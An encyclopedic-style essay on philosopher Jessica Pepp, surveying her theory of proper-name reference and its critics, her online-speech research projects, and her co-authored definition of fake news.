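# Jessica Pepp: Her Career and Her Work on Reference, Online Speech and AI-Generated Language

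## Education and early work on reference, to 2015

Jessica Pepp is a philosopher of language at Uppsala University in Sweden. Her central subject is reference, the relation between a word, as used on a given occasion, and the particular thing it is about. She has also written on lying, on fake news and other online speech (with Eliot Michaelson and Rachel Sterken), and more recently on whether text generated by large language models, a kind of AI system, refers to anything. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, counts her among the "neo-Donnellanians", philosophers who follow Keith Donnellan and reject Saul Kripke's account of names.

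### What ties a name to its bearer

When someone says "Barack Obama is a Democrat", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), the name refers to Barack Obama. Philosophers argue about why it does. Gottlob Frege's answer, the description theory, shaped most of the later discussion. According to Bianchi's *Introduction* to the collection *On Reference* (2015), Frege held in the 1890s that a speaker associates a condition, usually a description, with a word, and that the word refers to whatever meets the condition.

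Around 1970 Kripke and Donnellan produced cases that the description theory gets wrong. Suppose a speaker's only belief about Columbus is the false one that he was the first man to realise the earth was round. On the theory, her "Columbus" would refer to whoever did realise it first, yet she is plainly referring to Columbus. A speaker's description can also be true but too general. In Kripke's example, someone who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist" still refers to him when using his name, though the description fits thousands of people.

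Kripke replaced the description with a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from one person to the next. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman because her use traces back through earlier uses to the naming, even if she has forgotten who she got the name from. Kripke offered this only as a picture and, as Bianchi notes, had some doubt that anyone could turn it into a full theory.

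Donnellan explained reference by starting with what the speaker "has in mind." A woman at a party looks at a man and asks who the man drinking a martini is, but his glass contains water. On Donnellan's account, she has still asked about him because she had him in mind.

The two ideas are closer than they look. Kripke's story about Feynman leaves open what passes along the chain from one speaker to the next. It might be only the word and a convention for using it. Or, as Pepp points out in *What Determines the Reference of Names?* (2016), each speaker might cause the next to think of Feynman, so that every use of the name along the chain refers to him because the speaker has him in mind. Her later theory of names builds on the second reading.

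In 1977 Kripke accounted for Donnellan's cases by distinguishing semantic reference, what the words themselves refer to, from speaker's reference, what the speaker uses them to talk about. In his best-known example, two people see Smith in the distance, take him for Jones, and agree that Jones is raking the leaves. They are using a name that refers to Jones to talk about Smith. On Kripke's view, only semantic reference belongs to semantics, the study of what expressions mean, so Donnellan could be right about what people have in mind without this affecting semantics. In her first publications, Pepp argues against this division.

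### The case against convention

Pepp received her PhD from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2012, according to her Uppsala University staff profile, *Jessica Pepp*. In *Semantic Reference Not by Convention?*, Pepp (2009) thanks two UCLA workshops, the philosopher Joseph Almog, and a fellow doctoral student, Michaelson, whose *This and That* (2013) was also a UCLA dissertation on reference. A somewhat different version, "Two Conceptions of Semantic Reference", also appeared in 2009, in the proceedings of a workshop at the University of the Basque Country.

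The paper begins with claims that Pepp thinks nobody should dispute. Every utterance has a history of what gave rise to it. Words also have conventions of use, which often suggest a "conventional referent", the thing a speaker would be referring to if following the convention. The disagreement is over what makes something the referent.

On the conventional conception, which Pepp calls the standard one, a convention determines what a word refers to, sometimes with help from the context. English speakers use "I" to refer to themselves, so when Pepp says "I" the word refers to Pepp, however she came to say it on that occasion. On the historical conception, which she prefers, the referent is part of the explanation of how the word came to be uttered, because it is at the source of the chain of events that led to the utterance. A word has semantic reference, on this conception, only as uttered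 by someone at some time. Conventions can help a hearer work out what the referent is, but they don't determine it.

She illustrates the difference with email. A company has a policy of building each employee's address from their first name followed by their last name. A message arrives from an address containing "Theodore Thomas", and the recipient, who knows the policy, guesses that Theodore Thomas sent it. But the technician may have reversed the names, in which case the sender is Thomas Theodore. What the technician did when setting up the address determines who owns it, and the policy is only a guide to who that is. However, a technician sets up an address once and every later message relies on that, which looks rather like Kripke's naming of the baby. The analogy helps Pepp only if each utterance of a name corresponds to setting up a new address.

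A defender of convention will object that this is a category mistake, because utterances are things people do with a language that already has its meanings. Pepp responds by asking where the conventions came from. On Kripke's account, someone lays down a convention in a "baptism", which may use a description. The astronomer Leverrier, for example, introduced "Neptune" as the name of whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. But that description picks something out only if "Uranus" already refers. If "Uranus" also got its reference from a description, the words in that description must refer too, and so on. The series has to stop at an expression whose reference nobody fixed by description. One possibility is that a convention simply arose from people using a name.

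In one example, a woman sees a very strange-looking person and declares, "Garsaloosius walks among us", inventing the name on the spot because it seems to suit the stranger. No convention for the name exists yet, but she has used it, whereas saying that "Garsaloosius" has five syllables would only mention it. Pepp holds that nobody can use a linguistic expression that has no interpretation, and that a convention could not develop if the earliest uses had no interpretation. On this view, the name referred before any convention for it existed, so convention cannot be the foundation of semantic reference.

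Pepp considered two replies and admitted that she had no definitive answer to either. A conventionalist can say that the woman referred to the stranger but that her word had no referent until a convention formed. Pepp answers that "Garsaloosius" is a linguistic expression in use, not an inarticulate grunt, and has semantic reference if anything does. This comes close to restating the point at issue, since a follower of Kripke would call the case speaker's reference. Alternatively, the conventionalist can grant that the first use had historical semantic reference but hold that convention determines reference later. Pepp finds that view possible but ad hoc, because it splits semantic reference into one relation before the convention and a different one after it, though I am not sure the split is so bad.

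The argument supports only the narrower claim that some referring has to come before convention. Reference could still come to depend on convention later, just as a footpath can begin with people trampling the grass and later owe its existence to a law.

Pepp also conceded that she had not explained what kind of historical relation reference is. Donnellan had imagined an "omniscient observer of history" who could look back from an utterance to its referent. Under Pepp's conception, such an observer would know only that the referent is historically related to the utterance, as are many other things, including the speaker's grandparents. She presented this conception as a starting point for a theory of reference.

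### Formal semantics and the Determination View

In a conference paper from about 2010, *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination*, Pepp extended the dispute to formal semantics, which models natural languages with mathematical logic. A formal semanticist assigns a value to each basic expression and gives rules for combining the values, so that a finite vocabulary and grammar yield truth conditions for any number of sentences. These values stay the same from one use to the next, except that words like "I" get a rule instead of a fixed value. Speaker's reference varies with the occasion, so it is not part of the model, and Kripke's distinction gives a reason for leaving it out.

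Pepp offers formal semanticists two views of what speaker's reference is. According to the Process View, people think and talk about an object because it played the right part in producing the thought or the talk, much as people see an object because of its part in producing the seeing. On this view, if a speaker glimpses a rock, mistakes it for a man, and makes a remark about "the man I am looking at", she has referred to the rock because it prompted her remark, even if a real man is also in view. According to the Determination View, people think and talk about an object by invoking some property that it alone has. In this example, the property of being the man she is looking at would pick out the real man.

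Pepp argues that the Process View creates a problem for formal semanticists. If the view is right about speaker's reference, then the process already explains how people refer with words. The speaker's grasp of linguistic conventions is part of that explanation, because it helped lead her to choose those words. The further fact that the conventions single out a certain object explains nothing more. Semantic reference then becomes an artificial notion, which is awkward for a discipline meant to explain how people use and understand language. To avoid this, semanticists have strong reason to adopt the Determination View for both kinds of reference. On that view, a property in the speaker's intention singles out the referent for speaker's reference, and a property in the meaning of her words does so for semantic reference. Both kinds of reference are then equally real, but semanticists who had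 hoped to stay neutral about psychology would need a substantive theory of how people think about objects.

A semanticist might reject the choice. Sciences successfully use theoretical notions that correspond to no single step in a causal process, and semantic reference could be justified if it helps predict when sentences are true. Pepp would have to reply that such a theory no longer has to fit people's judgements about what speakers refer to, and some semanticists would accept that consequence.

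Her doubts about the Determination View itself go back to the cases that refuted the description theory. She adds an example of Donnellan's to the Columbus case. A child meets a man called Tom at their parents' party and afterwards remembers him only as a man who was at a party of theirs. Many men fit that description, but the child can still refer to this one as "Tom" and, Pepp adds, think of him. Her slogan is that "reference is prior to attribution", meaning that people first have a thing in mind and then credit it with properties, sometimes wrongly. She allows that thinking of a thing may always involve attributing some property to it, but the property need not settle which thing the person is thinking of. Similarly, seeing always involves an image on the retina, but the image doesn't settle which object a person sees.

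Pepp did not claim this was conclusive. One difficulty derives from the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine. Rabbits and undetached parts of rabbits have the same effects on people, so a complete causal history would not show which of them a speaker's "rabbit" refers to. Some philosophers conclude that only the speaker's concepts could determine which. Pepp also noted that speakers might borrow identifying properties from one another, as later users of "Neptune" rely on Leverrier's description. That would explain the Columbus case more easily than the case of Tom, whom the child met in person.

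### The dissertation and the chapters of 2012 and 2015

Pepp's dissertation, *Locating Semantic Reference*, followed in 2012. The title fits the question she had pursued in both papers, whether the reference that matters to semantics lies in the conventions of a language or in the events that lead a speaker to utter a word. By then she was also working on how having something in mind passes from one person to another. In the 2016 draft, Pepp lists her own 2012 work, most likely the dissertation, beside accounts of this process by Almog and by David Kaplan, a UCLA philosopher of language.

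Pepp's approach needs such an account. If a speaker who has heard of Feynman but never met him refers to him by name because she has him in mind, then hearing the name must have brought him to mind. She also can't be thinking of him merely by way of the word "Feynman". Otherwise her thought would depend on the word's reference, which Pepp wants the thought to determine.

The same year, MIT Press published *Reference and Referring*, a collection from the thirteenth Inland Northwest Philosophy Conference, and Pepp wrote its 32-page opening survey. In a review of the collection, Balcerak Jackson (2013) found the survey helpful in separating semantic questions about reference from metasemantic ones, and both from wider questions about the metaphysics of reference and content. It is a semantic question what "Feynman" refers to, and a metasemantic question what makes the name refer to him. By that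 standard, Pepp's own early papers are mostly metasemantics, despite their titles.

Elsewhere in the volume, Mark Hinchliff argued that philosophers should stop asking what makes a name refer for an individual speaker. He held that, except when naming something, speakers use a name with the reference it already has in their public language. Balcerak Jackson replied that philosophers must then ask what makes someone a speaker of that language, and that the old theories, with slight changes, answer this question too.

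Pepp broadened her criticism of formal semantics in 2015, in *A Unified Treatment of (Pro-)Nominals in Ordinary English*, a chapter she wrote with Almog and Paul Nichols. Formal semanticists commonly treat pronouns as the variables of logic. They analyse "Every boy loves his mother" as "for every x, if x is a boy, then x loves x's mother", which makes "his" a placeholder with no referent of its own. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the three authors reject the assumption that predicate logic, the source of these variables, provides the right framework for English pronouns and other nominal expressions. They instead outline a directly referential semantics, in which an expression contributes only the thing it refers to. Sentences like "Every boy loves his mother" look like the hardest test for this approach, since "his" doesn't seem to refer to any particular boy.

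The chapter appeared in *On Reference*, edited by Bianchi, alongside Genoveva Martí's attack on the idea that reference depends on having the referent in mind. Her stated targets included Kaplan and Almog, but the argument applies to Pepp as well. Bochner (2015), reviewing *On Reference*, reports that Martí used variations on the case of Smith and Jones, in which a speaker has one man in mind but talks about another because she has used the other man's name. Having the referent in mind is then not sufficient for a name to refer to it. Martí held that it isn't necessary either, since a speaker need only take part in an established practice of using the name. Bochner found the argument illuminating and had published a similar one himself. The argument has force, because when the man with the rake is Smith, many people would judge that "Jones is raking the leaves" is false, and the speaker's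 thoughts about Smith don't make it true.

Also in 2015, the University of Turku in Finland awarded Pepp a docentship, a senior Nordic academic qualification that is not a job. She was at Umeå University in northern Sweden by 24 May 2016, the date on the draft in which she took up Martí's challenge.

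## What makes a name refer: Pepp's theory and its critics, 2016 to 2026

The 2016 draft grew into Pepp's main paper on names, *What Determines the Reference of Names? What Determines the Objects of Thought*, which *Erkenntnis* published online in July 2018. In it, Pepp asks which part of the description theory Kripke and Donnellan refuted.

Pepp calls the requirement they attacked Referent Identification. It holds that a speaker must associate a name with a condition only its referent satisfies. She traces it to two other claims that Frege held. According to Cognitive Priority, a name used on a particular occasion refers to a thing because the speaker is thinking of that thing and the use expresses that thinking. According to Object of Thought Identification, nobody can think of a thing without a condition that singles it out. These two claims together imply Referent Identification, so Kripke's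 Feynman case against Referent Identification shows that at least one of them is false, but not which.

Philosophers who accept the case have mostly given up Cognitive Priority. They hold that a linguistic convention connects the speaker's word to its referent, a position Pepp calls the Conventional Stance. She gives up Object of Thought Identification instead. On her view, people can think of Feynman without any means of singling him out. She argues for keeping Cognitive Priority mostly by elimination, trying to show that conventions can't connect a word to its referent.

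### Playing back a name

One of her main opponents is Bianchi, the editor of *On Reference*. In his chapter there, *Repetition and reference* (2015), Bianchi tried to develop Kripke's chain of communication into a theory. On his account, each use of a name repeats an earlier one and inherits its reference, back to the use that introduced the name. The speaker need not be thinking of the referent.

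Copying sometimes preserves reference. The names in a photocopied text refer to whatever they referred to in the original, even though a photocopier has no thoughts. Pepp accepts this but doubts that ordinary speech works the same way. She imagines a woman who speaks by playing recordings of other people's words. In one recording, somebody says "Bianchi" to refer to the bicycle company of that name. If the woman plays it absent-mindedly, or to test the equipment, Pepp allows that the sound still refers to the company. But if she plays it to say something about Bianchi the philosopher, the word refers to the philosopher, wherever the recording came from. Pepp concludes that the recording's origin is also irrelevant when the woman plays it to talk about the company, and that the word then refers to the company for the same reason it refers to the philosopher in the other case.

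The children's game of telephone shows the same contrast without any equipment. Each child whispers to the next what they just heard. If nobody makes a mistake, the last child's "Peter" may refer to the same person as the first child's, purely by repetition. Children gossiping about Peter, by contrast, would be speaking from their own thoughts about him.

Bianchi could answer that the woman presumably learned the philosopher's name from conversation or print, and that she may be repeating those earlier uses, whatever sound she now makes to do it. On his view, memory can store a name for a long time between uses. The playback case would then show only that copying a sound is not enough. But the woman knows two Bianchis, and something has to make her utterance a repetition of one name and not the other. If her thinking of the philosopher does this, Bianchi's answer depends on Cognitive Priority.

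Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they got it from. Pepp argues that this doesn't help. If the intention picks out the referent by a condition, such as being the person my teacher was talking about, Kripke is back to the description theory. A speaker who merely intends to repeat the name is like someone playing telephone. Any other intention would have to create a special act of referring that preserves reference, and nobody has explained what that act is.

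Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, explains borrowing without any such intention. A borrowed name refers to its bearer because the speaker's ability to use the name caused the utterance, and that ability goes back, through other speakers, to people who perceived the bearer. The speaker may have no idea who passed the name on. Someone who knows two Bianchis would have two such abilities, and which of them produced the word would be a causal question. Pepp discusses Devitt's treatment of intentions only in a footnote, which leaves a gap in her argument by elimination. Still, she might claim Devitt as a partial ally because, as Bianchi (2020) points out in *Reference and Causal Chains*, he wrote in 1974 that a name designates, roughly, the object the speaker had in mind.

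### Joining a practice

Other defenders of convention don't appeal to copying. The philosopher Howard Wettstein compares names to numbers that a society assigns to people at birth. A number refers to a person simply because it is that person's number, whatever the speaker is thinking. Pepp replies that many people share a name, so on this model a single use of the name would refer to all of them, or perhaps to nobody. Wettstein also concedes that someone who makes up a name doesn't refer to a stranger who happens to have it.

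The 2016 draft contains two examples against this model that are not in the published paper. In one, Pepp is about to give a lecture and calls out that there is a phone call for Peter Jacobsen, just to see whether anyone comes forward. One man in the hall has that name, and he comes forward. The audience will assume that she referred to him, but Pepp denies that her made-up name became part of the practice of calling him "Peter Jacobsen". She compares this to a foreigner in Britain absent-mindedly holding up two fingers, palm inwards, which is an insult there. In her view, the local practice doesn't turn the movement into an expression of disdain. That comparison is less helpful to her, since many people would say that the foreigner made a rude gesture without meaning to.

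Martí's *Reference without Cognition* holds that speakers refer by joining a practice of using the name. Pepp takes her to mean that they intend to follow a particular practice, and objects that ordinary speakers often couldn't say which one. For example, Richard Feynman's sister Joan was also a famous physicist. A speaker who has heard of both, but forgotten who told him about either, may have no description that fits the practice of calling Richard "Feynman" but not the practice of calling Joan "Feynman". Small children even use names without having any idea of a linguistic convention. Speakers' ignorance therefore refutes the view that they pick out the practice by description, just as it refuted the view that they pick out the referent that way.

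The point about children is the better one. Pepp herself thinks people can have Feynman in mind without being able to single him out. Martí could similarly say that a speaker who has come into contact with a practice can intend to follow it without being able to describe it.

Martí's case of Patrick O'Grady appears in both versions of the paper. In one part of Ireland, every town by custom has exactly one man called Patrick O'Grady. A visitor who knows this walks into a pub and says, "I am looking for Patrick O'Grady." According to Martí, the visitor refers to the local man, even though nobody has told her about him in particular and she can't be thinking of him.

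In the draft, Pepp suggests that the visitor may be picking the man out by a description, something like "the resident of this town who has that name". To rule this out, she changes the story so that the visitor believes Patrick O'Grady is a fictional patron of each town. If the visitor still seems to refer to the real man, Pepp says, it is because the visitor knows which local practice she is joining. The published version drops the fictional patron but keeps this diagnosis. Pepp replies that speakers can rarely identify a practice so precisely, so the case doesn't explain how names normally refer. That is fair, but it leaves an exception to Cognitive Priority, because Pepp allows that a convention can sometimes supply a referent the speaker isn't thinking of.

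Pepp makes a further concession about another of Martí's cases. A woman overhears people using a name for one man, B, and wrongly thinks they are discussing another man, A, whom she has just seen leaving. She joins in and uses the name. Martí thinks the woman's use of the name clearly refers to B. Pepp thinks it unclear whom the woman refers to or intends to refer to, but grants that only B fits the convention. Since Martí allows that the conversation made the woman think of B, the reference to B could depend on both her thinking and the convention. In 2009, Pepp had treated conventions only as a guide for the hearer.

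### Thinking of Cicero

A speaker may also ask "Who was Cicero?" after hearing the name for the first time. Wettstein sees such cases as evidence that practices make a name refer, because the speaker has no idea who Cicero was. Pepp replies that hearing the name made the speaker think of Cicero, even if all she thinks is that she has never heard of him.

To support this, Pepp supposes that the woman doesn't catch the name and asks, "Who was that?" She still seems to be asking about Cicero. But as a referee for the journal pointed out, the rules for pronouns might explain this, since "that" may take its reference from the other speaker's "Cicero". Pepp therefore adds a second story. Much later, when the woman has forgotten both the name and the conversation, someone at a pub quiz challenges her to name three Roman orators. "Oh, him… that guy," she says, and wonders whether he was even Roman.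 If the overheard conversation caused this remark, her "him" plausibly refers to Cicero, and no practice of using his name explains why.

This is the best positive evidence in the paper. It suggests that people can keep thinking of someone after losing his name, and that this thinking can determine what a pronoun refers to. It is less clear that names work the same way, because names, unlike "him", have established bearers.

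Pepp leaves open what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another. She took up that question in two later papers in the journal *Theoria*, *Is Dickie's Account of Aboutness-Fixing Explanatory?* (2020) and *Towards a sensible bifurcationism* (2022), both on the University of Oslo's *Jessica Alden Pepp* publication list.

### Targeted and untargeted uses

Pepp (2024) gave Kripke's picture a larger role than she had before. In *Proper Names and the Referential-Attributive Distinction*, a seminar at Umeå, she proposed that Donnellan is right about some uses of names and Kripke about others. The title refers to Donnellan's distinction between attributive and referential uses of descriptions. In an example of Devitt's, Fiona finds Smith's body and uses "Smith's murderer" attributively, to mean whoever killed him. Months later, she watches the man in the dock and calls him "Smith's murderer",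 using the description referentially to talk about someone she has in mind.

Pepp develops the idea in a chapter, "Towards a New 'Kripke-Donnellan Theory' of Proper Name Reference", forthcoming in the collection *50 Years of Naming & Necessity*. The account that follows relies on the passages Devitt quotes in his reply to the chapter. In a targeted use of a name, the speaker calls attention to something she has singled out in some way other than as the name's bearer. She might be looking at it or remember having seen it. Someone who reads an unfamiliar name off a roll call has no such target. An untargeted use refers to the name's established bearer, as Kripke held.

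Pepp considers two versions of the theory for targeted uses. On the stronger version, the name refers to the target, regardless of who normally bears the name. On the weaker version, it refers to the target only if the target also bears the name, and otherwise to nothing. When two people see Smith raking leaves and call him "Jones", the name refers to Smith on the stronger version, to nothing on the weaker one, and to Jones on Kripke's view.

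Kripke could dismiss targeted uses as a matter of speaker's reference, not semantics. Pepp answers with the Argument from Convention, which Devitt had devised for descriptions. According to this argument, if people regularly use an expression in a certain way, that is evidence that the use is part of its meaning. Dead metaphors got their present meanings through such regular use. Pepp says that targeted uses of names are regular too, and that hearers need no unusual inference to understand them.

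How much of Cognitive Priority survives depends on what can be a target. Most people who talk about Feynman have never seen him. If hearing about him is enough to make him a target, then most uses of names are targeted and Pepp's view has changed little since 2018. If it isn't, Kripke's account covers nearly every name of someone distant or dead. Devitt takes her to mean that hearing about someone isn't enough, although Pepp gives seeing and remembering only as examples.

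### Devitt's reply

Devitt complains that Pepp never explains what makes something the target of a use. He fills the gap with his own theory, on which the target is the thing whose perception, past or present, leads the speaker to use the name. The complaint is fair, and it matters more here than in 2018 because the theory now needs a boundary between two kinds of use. But the lack of an explanation doesn't show that the distinction is wrong.

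Devitt's main example is meant to show that it is. During the Vietnam War, a cynical journalist called Bruce watches the American commander, General Westmoreland, at his desk and remarks, "Napoleon is inventing his body count." Bruce is talking about Westmoreland, but he chose the name "Napoleon" because it refers to the French emperor, and the irony depends on this. Devitt therefore distinguishes two causal processes. Seeing Westmoreland led to the thought that Bruce expressed, and Bruce's familiarity with the ordinary use of "Napoleon" led to his choice of word. Devitt holds that the word semantically refers to Napoleon. He argues that Pepp has to deny this because Westmoreland is the target, so the name refers to him on the stronger version of her theory and to nothing on the weaker one.

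This is a serious problem for the stronger version. If "Napoleon" literally refers to Westmoreland here, Bruce has made a plain statement about Westmoreland and the irony is hard to find. The weaker version fares better, partly because Devitt's own theory of descriptions has a similar consequence. He thinks that when a speaker uses "the emperor" referentially, the word "emperor" helps to determine the referent. If Bruce had said "The emperor is inventing his body count", his description would apparently have failed to refer to Westmoreland, who was no emperor. The joke would still have worked, because everyone knows what "emperor" means. Similarly, Pepp could say that the irony needs only that everyone knows whose name "Napoleon" is. But she can't easily explain why a pedant could reply that Napoleon died in 1821, since the pedant seems to have understood Bruce's words and missed only his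 point.

Devitt also denies that the Argument from Convention supports Pepp. People do regularly use names for things they can see, but she needs evidence that they are then expressing a different kind of thought, one whose reference depends on what they are seeing. Suppose a woman who has known Jones for years sees him and says his name. Her earlier thoughts about Jones already referred to him through the causal network behind the name, and they helped to produce the new thought. Devitt sees no reason why the new thought should get its reference in some other way. He also points out that "That is Jones" can be informative. If "Jones" referred to the man only because the speaker was looking at him, as "that" does, the sentence ought to be trivial.

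The point about "That is Jones" counts only against the stronger version, because on the weaker one the name adds that the man is its bearer, but the demand for evidence applies to both. When a speaker correctly names someone she sees, Kripke's theory and both versions of Pepp's give the same referent, so these everyday cases don't favor any of them over the others. The evidence would have to come from mistakes and jokes. Pepp has argued that it is often unclear what people refer to when they are mistaken, which makes it harder for her to use mistakes as evidence against Kripke.

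Devitt does give targeted uses some importance. Each correct one adds a causal link between the name and its bearer. A pattern of mistaken ones can eventually make the name refer to what speakers are looking at when they use it, though a single use can't. "Madagascar", for example, named part of the African mainland until a misunderstanding by Marco Polo led people to apply it to the island.

### Bianchi's reply

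Devitt disputes the details of the compromise, but Bianchi (2026) rejects any compromise. In *Towards a Thoroughly Kripkean Theory of Proper Name Reference*, he argues that Kripke's and Donnellan's views are "fundamentally irreconcilable" and that there are compelling reasons to prefer Kripke's.

The disagreement goes back to Bianchi and Bonanini's *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?* (2014). They argued that, for Donnellan, speakers never borrow the reference of a name. Each use gets its reference afresh from what the speaker has in mind, even if she has it in mind only because someone told her about it. For Kripke, borrowing is fundamental. Devitt still thinks Donnellan's and Kripke's proposals are similar.

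Bianchi's preference for Kripke comes from a wider view of language. Bianchi (2022), in *Back to the Golden Age*, argues that a name refers because of its history, most of which has nothing to do with the present speaker. He borrows Kaplan's term "subjectivist semantics" for the opposing view, on which speakers give their words meaning instead of receiving the meaning along with the words. Kaplan was criticizing Frege and Russell, but Bianchi thinks the criticism applies to Donnellan too. It would also apply to Cognitive Priority.

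Bianchi is right that nobody can accept everything that both philosophers said, since their pictures give different referents in the leaf-raking case. But Pepp applies the two pictures to different uses, which is consistent as long as neither picture is taken to cover every name. Bianchi's objection therefore needs a further argument that targeted uses are not special, which Devitt also wants to show.

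The weaker version is also closer to Kripke's view than the word "irreconcilable" suggests. The two differ only when the speaker has targeted something that doesn't bear the name, in which case the weaker version gives the name no referent. This makes it easier to defend than the stronger version, but it loses much of what made Donnellan's picture attractive, since the people watching Smith no longer refer to him by "Jones". Pepp does not appear to have answered either critic in print.

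## Uppsala, Oslo and the study of online speech, 2018 to 2024

By the time *Erkenntnis* printed her paper on names in 2019, Pepp had moved from Umeå to Uppsala. PhilPeople's *Past events* lists workshops in Uppsala among her events from June 2017, and from January 2019 she held a Burman fellowship at the university. In April 2024, her Uppsala University staff profile listed her as a researcher in theoretical philosophy, which in Sweden includes the philosophy of language. She was still at Uppsala in December 2025, when Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Swedish Research Council Grant Winners* (2025) named her as leader of a new project on large language models.

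By then she had spent several years writing about online speech with Michaelson and Sterken. Michaelson, a fellow student at UCLA who went on to King's College London, works on words whose reference shifts with context, such as "that" and "she". According to ACLS's *Eliot Michaelson*, an abstract of his dissertation, he rejected the standard view that such words refer to whatever the speaker has in mind, because confused speakers can refer without having any single object in mind. Someone who has mistaken a pair of twins for one person, for example, can still point at one of them and say "she". His alternative appeals to the speaker's plans. He therefore doubted an idea close to the centre of Pepp's own theory.

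Rachel Sterken, of the University of Hong Kong, has worked on generics, which are sentences like "Tigers are striped" that generalise but allow exceptions.

### The grants

This work began with a small Norwegian-funded network called New Frontiers of Speech. According to the Research Council of Norway, it studied lying, silencing, the foundations of meaning, meaning change and authorship. Its members held three workshops, published two articles on fake news and applied five times for further funding. The project record does not include any names, but the two articles are almost certainly those by Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken.

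Uppsala University's *Nils Franzén and Jessica Pepp awarded project grants* (2019) reported in November that the Swedish Research Council would fund Pepp's project "New Frontiers of Speech: Philosophy of Language in the Information Age". She led the project from 2020 to 2022. According to Uppsala University's *New Frontiers of Speech*, its motivating hypothesis was that digital media may force philosophers to rethink or replace some of their central notions, including communicative intentions, contexts of use and mutual knowledge.

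For example, a café owner standing in her doorway calls out, "Still open, come in out of the rain!" Her communicative intention is that the people passing understand her. The context of use settles which café and which afternoon she is talking about. She and the passers-by can all see the rain, and can see that the others see it, so they have mutual knowledge of it. Suppose she posts the same words online, and someone in another country reads them the next day because a stranger passed them on. The owner had no such reader in mind, the reader may not know where or when she wrote, and they share almost no knowledge of each other.

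The project's hypothesis concerns what attention to digital media reveals, so it could hold even if the problems are older than the internet. A sceptic could say that a note pinned to the café door raises the same problems, as letters and books have for centuries. Philosophers were already puzzling over "I am not here now" on answering machines. If the old notions never fitted writing very well, online speech may have made the misfit too common to ignore.

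The project had three parts, on semantics, metasemantics and pragmatics (the study of what speakers use expressions to do). Pepp's work on names had been mostly in metasemantics. The four researchers came from philosophy and linguistics, and they had collaborators in computer and information science, cognitive science and global affairs. The University of Hong Kong's grant record, titled *New Frontiers of Speech*, lists the roles in reverse, with Sterken as principal investigator and Pepp as co-investigator. It probably covers only the Hong Kong share of the Swedish grant. The record gives an amount of 822,000, with no currency stated, for 41 months from July 2020. That period ends about a year after the end date in Pepp's profile.

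The Research Council of Norway funded the sister project at Oslo, which ran from August 2020 to July 2024. Sterken led it, and the University of Oslo lists Michaelson and Pepp as its two cooperating partners. The University of Hong Kong's record, with its title misprinted as *New Prontiers of Speech*, lists an amount of 1,112,722, again without a currency.

The Oslo researchers set out to develop a view they called Revisionism. In one summary from the Research Council of Norway, this is the view that new technology has substantially changed the nature of meaning and communication, "or at least revealed that they are not as we thought". These are two different claims. If communication has changed, the older theories may still be right about face-to-face conversation, but if technology has only exposed their faults, they were wrong about that too. A hashtag is some evidence for the change,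 since it is a new device whose meaning has to be explained, but most of the project's other questions are compatible with either claim.

In several of those questions, the researchers asked how to account for the content of "speech" produced by bots and AI systems, and whether such systems can lie or mislead. Suppose a bot assembles and posts a message giving the wrong closing time for a polling station. No person composed the message or had that polling station in mind, yet voters will understand it and some may stay at home. Pepp's theory of names starts from what a speaker is thinking of, so it has no obvious account of such a message.

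### ConceptLab

Besides the project, Oslo had ConceptLab, which a University of Oslo staff page describes as a research centre on conceptual engineering. Conceptual engineers ask whether the concepts people use are good ones and how to improve or replace them. For example, mathematicians replaced the early concept of a set because it led to contradictions. At a June 2022 conference that ConceptLab helped to organise, the philosopher Neil Barton argued that the replacement needs re-engineering too.

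Sterken and Michaelson both spoke at the centre. In a 2018 talk listed in ConceptLab's *Events*, Michaelson discussed sentences like "Every bottle is empty", which are almost never about every bottle in the world. He doubted that speakers have an exact restriction in mind and suggested that their thoughts are often vague. *Events* also lists workshops on "speech act engineering" and on difficulties in communicating online.

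Pepp's own link to ConceptLab is weaker. In June 2022 ConceptLab, New Frontiers of Speech and a Hong Kong laboratory on AI and the humanities arranged a workshop called "Communicating with AI". Its opening talk, "The Alignment Problem in Human-AI Communication", was by Sterken, Michaelson and Pepp, though the list of speakers above the schedule omits Pepp. The University of Oslo also lists her among its temporary philosophy staff, on a page dated 4 August 2020, three days after the Oslo project began. The page does not mention ConceptLab. Most likely, Oslo listed her because of the project, and she worked alongside the centre without belonging to it.

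### Fake news

The trio's best-known paper, *What's New About Fake News?*, came out in 2019, before either of the larger grants began. The term "fake news" had quickly become prominent in 2016. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, people were soon using it so broadly that it risked becoming meaningless, and some philosophers had tried to rescue it with a more precise account.

Regina Rini had defined a fake news story in 2017 as one that purports to describe real events, typically by imitating traditional reporting, and that its creators know is significantly false. Under her definition, they also send it out hoping both that people will share it widely and that it will deceive some of them.

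Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken drop the requirement of deceit. They define fake news as the broad spread of stories that were not produced by standard journalistic practices, but that the people spreading them treat as if they were. Suppose a man invents a scandal about a politician because each click earns him advertising money, and he doesn't care whether anyone believes it. His readers take it for reporting and share it in good faith. This is fake news under the definition, even if nobody involved was trying to deceive anyone.

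The definition also focuses on the people who pass a story on rather than on its writer. A satirical article becomes fake news once enough readers share it as a report, not as a joke. The three later returned to the distinction between satire and fake news in a handbook chapter, *Fake News and Fictional News* (2024).

More surprisingly, fake news need not be false, much as a fake Rolex can keep good time. If someone makes up a story that a minister has resigned, and the minister happens to have resigned that morning, the story still meets the definition, which seems right.

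The weak point of the definition is the phrase "standard journalistic practices". Suppose a bystander films a police beating and posts an accurate account, which thousands of people share as news. If they are treating it as journalism, it is fake news under the definition, which few people would accept. Pepp and her co-authors could reply that the sharers are treating it as an eyewitness report. But eyewitness reports and newspaper articles look much alike on a social media feed, so it may be hard to tell how anyone is treating the post. State broadcasters that routinely invent stories pose the opposite problem. They too have regular practices, so their stories could fall outside the definition unless someone explains why those practices are not standard.

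Still, the three had a reason to put journalism at the centre. In a 2022 chapter, *Relevance-Based Knowledge Resistance in Public Conversations*, they describe public conversations as diffuse, continuing discussions of the news that people need as members of some group, such as a town or a profession. Journalism largely keeps these conversations going. People therefore give a story that passes for journalism a standing it hasn't earned, which does damage whatever its author intended.

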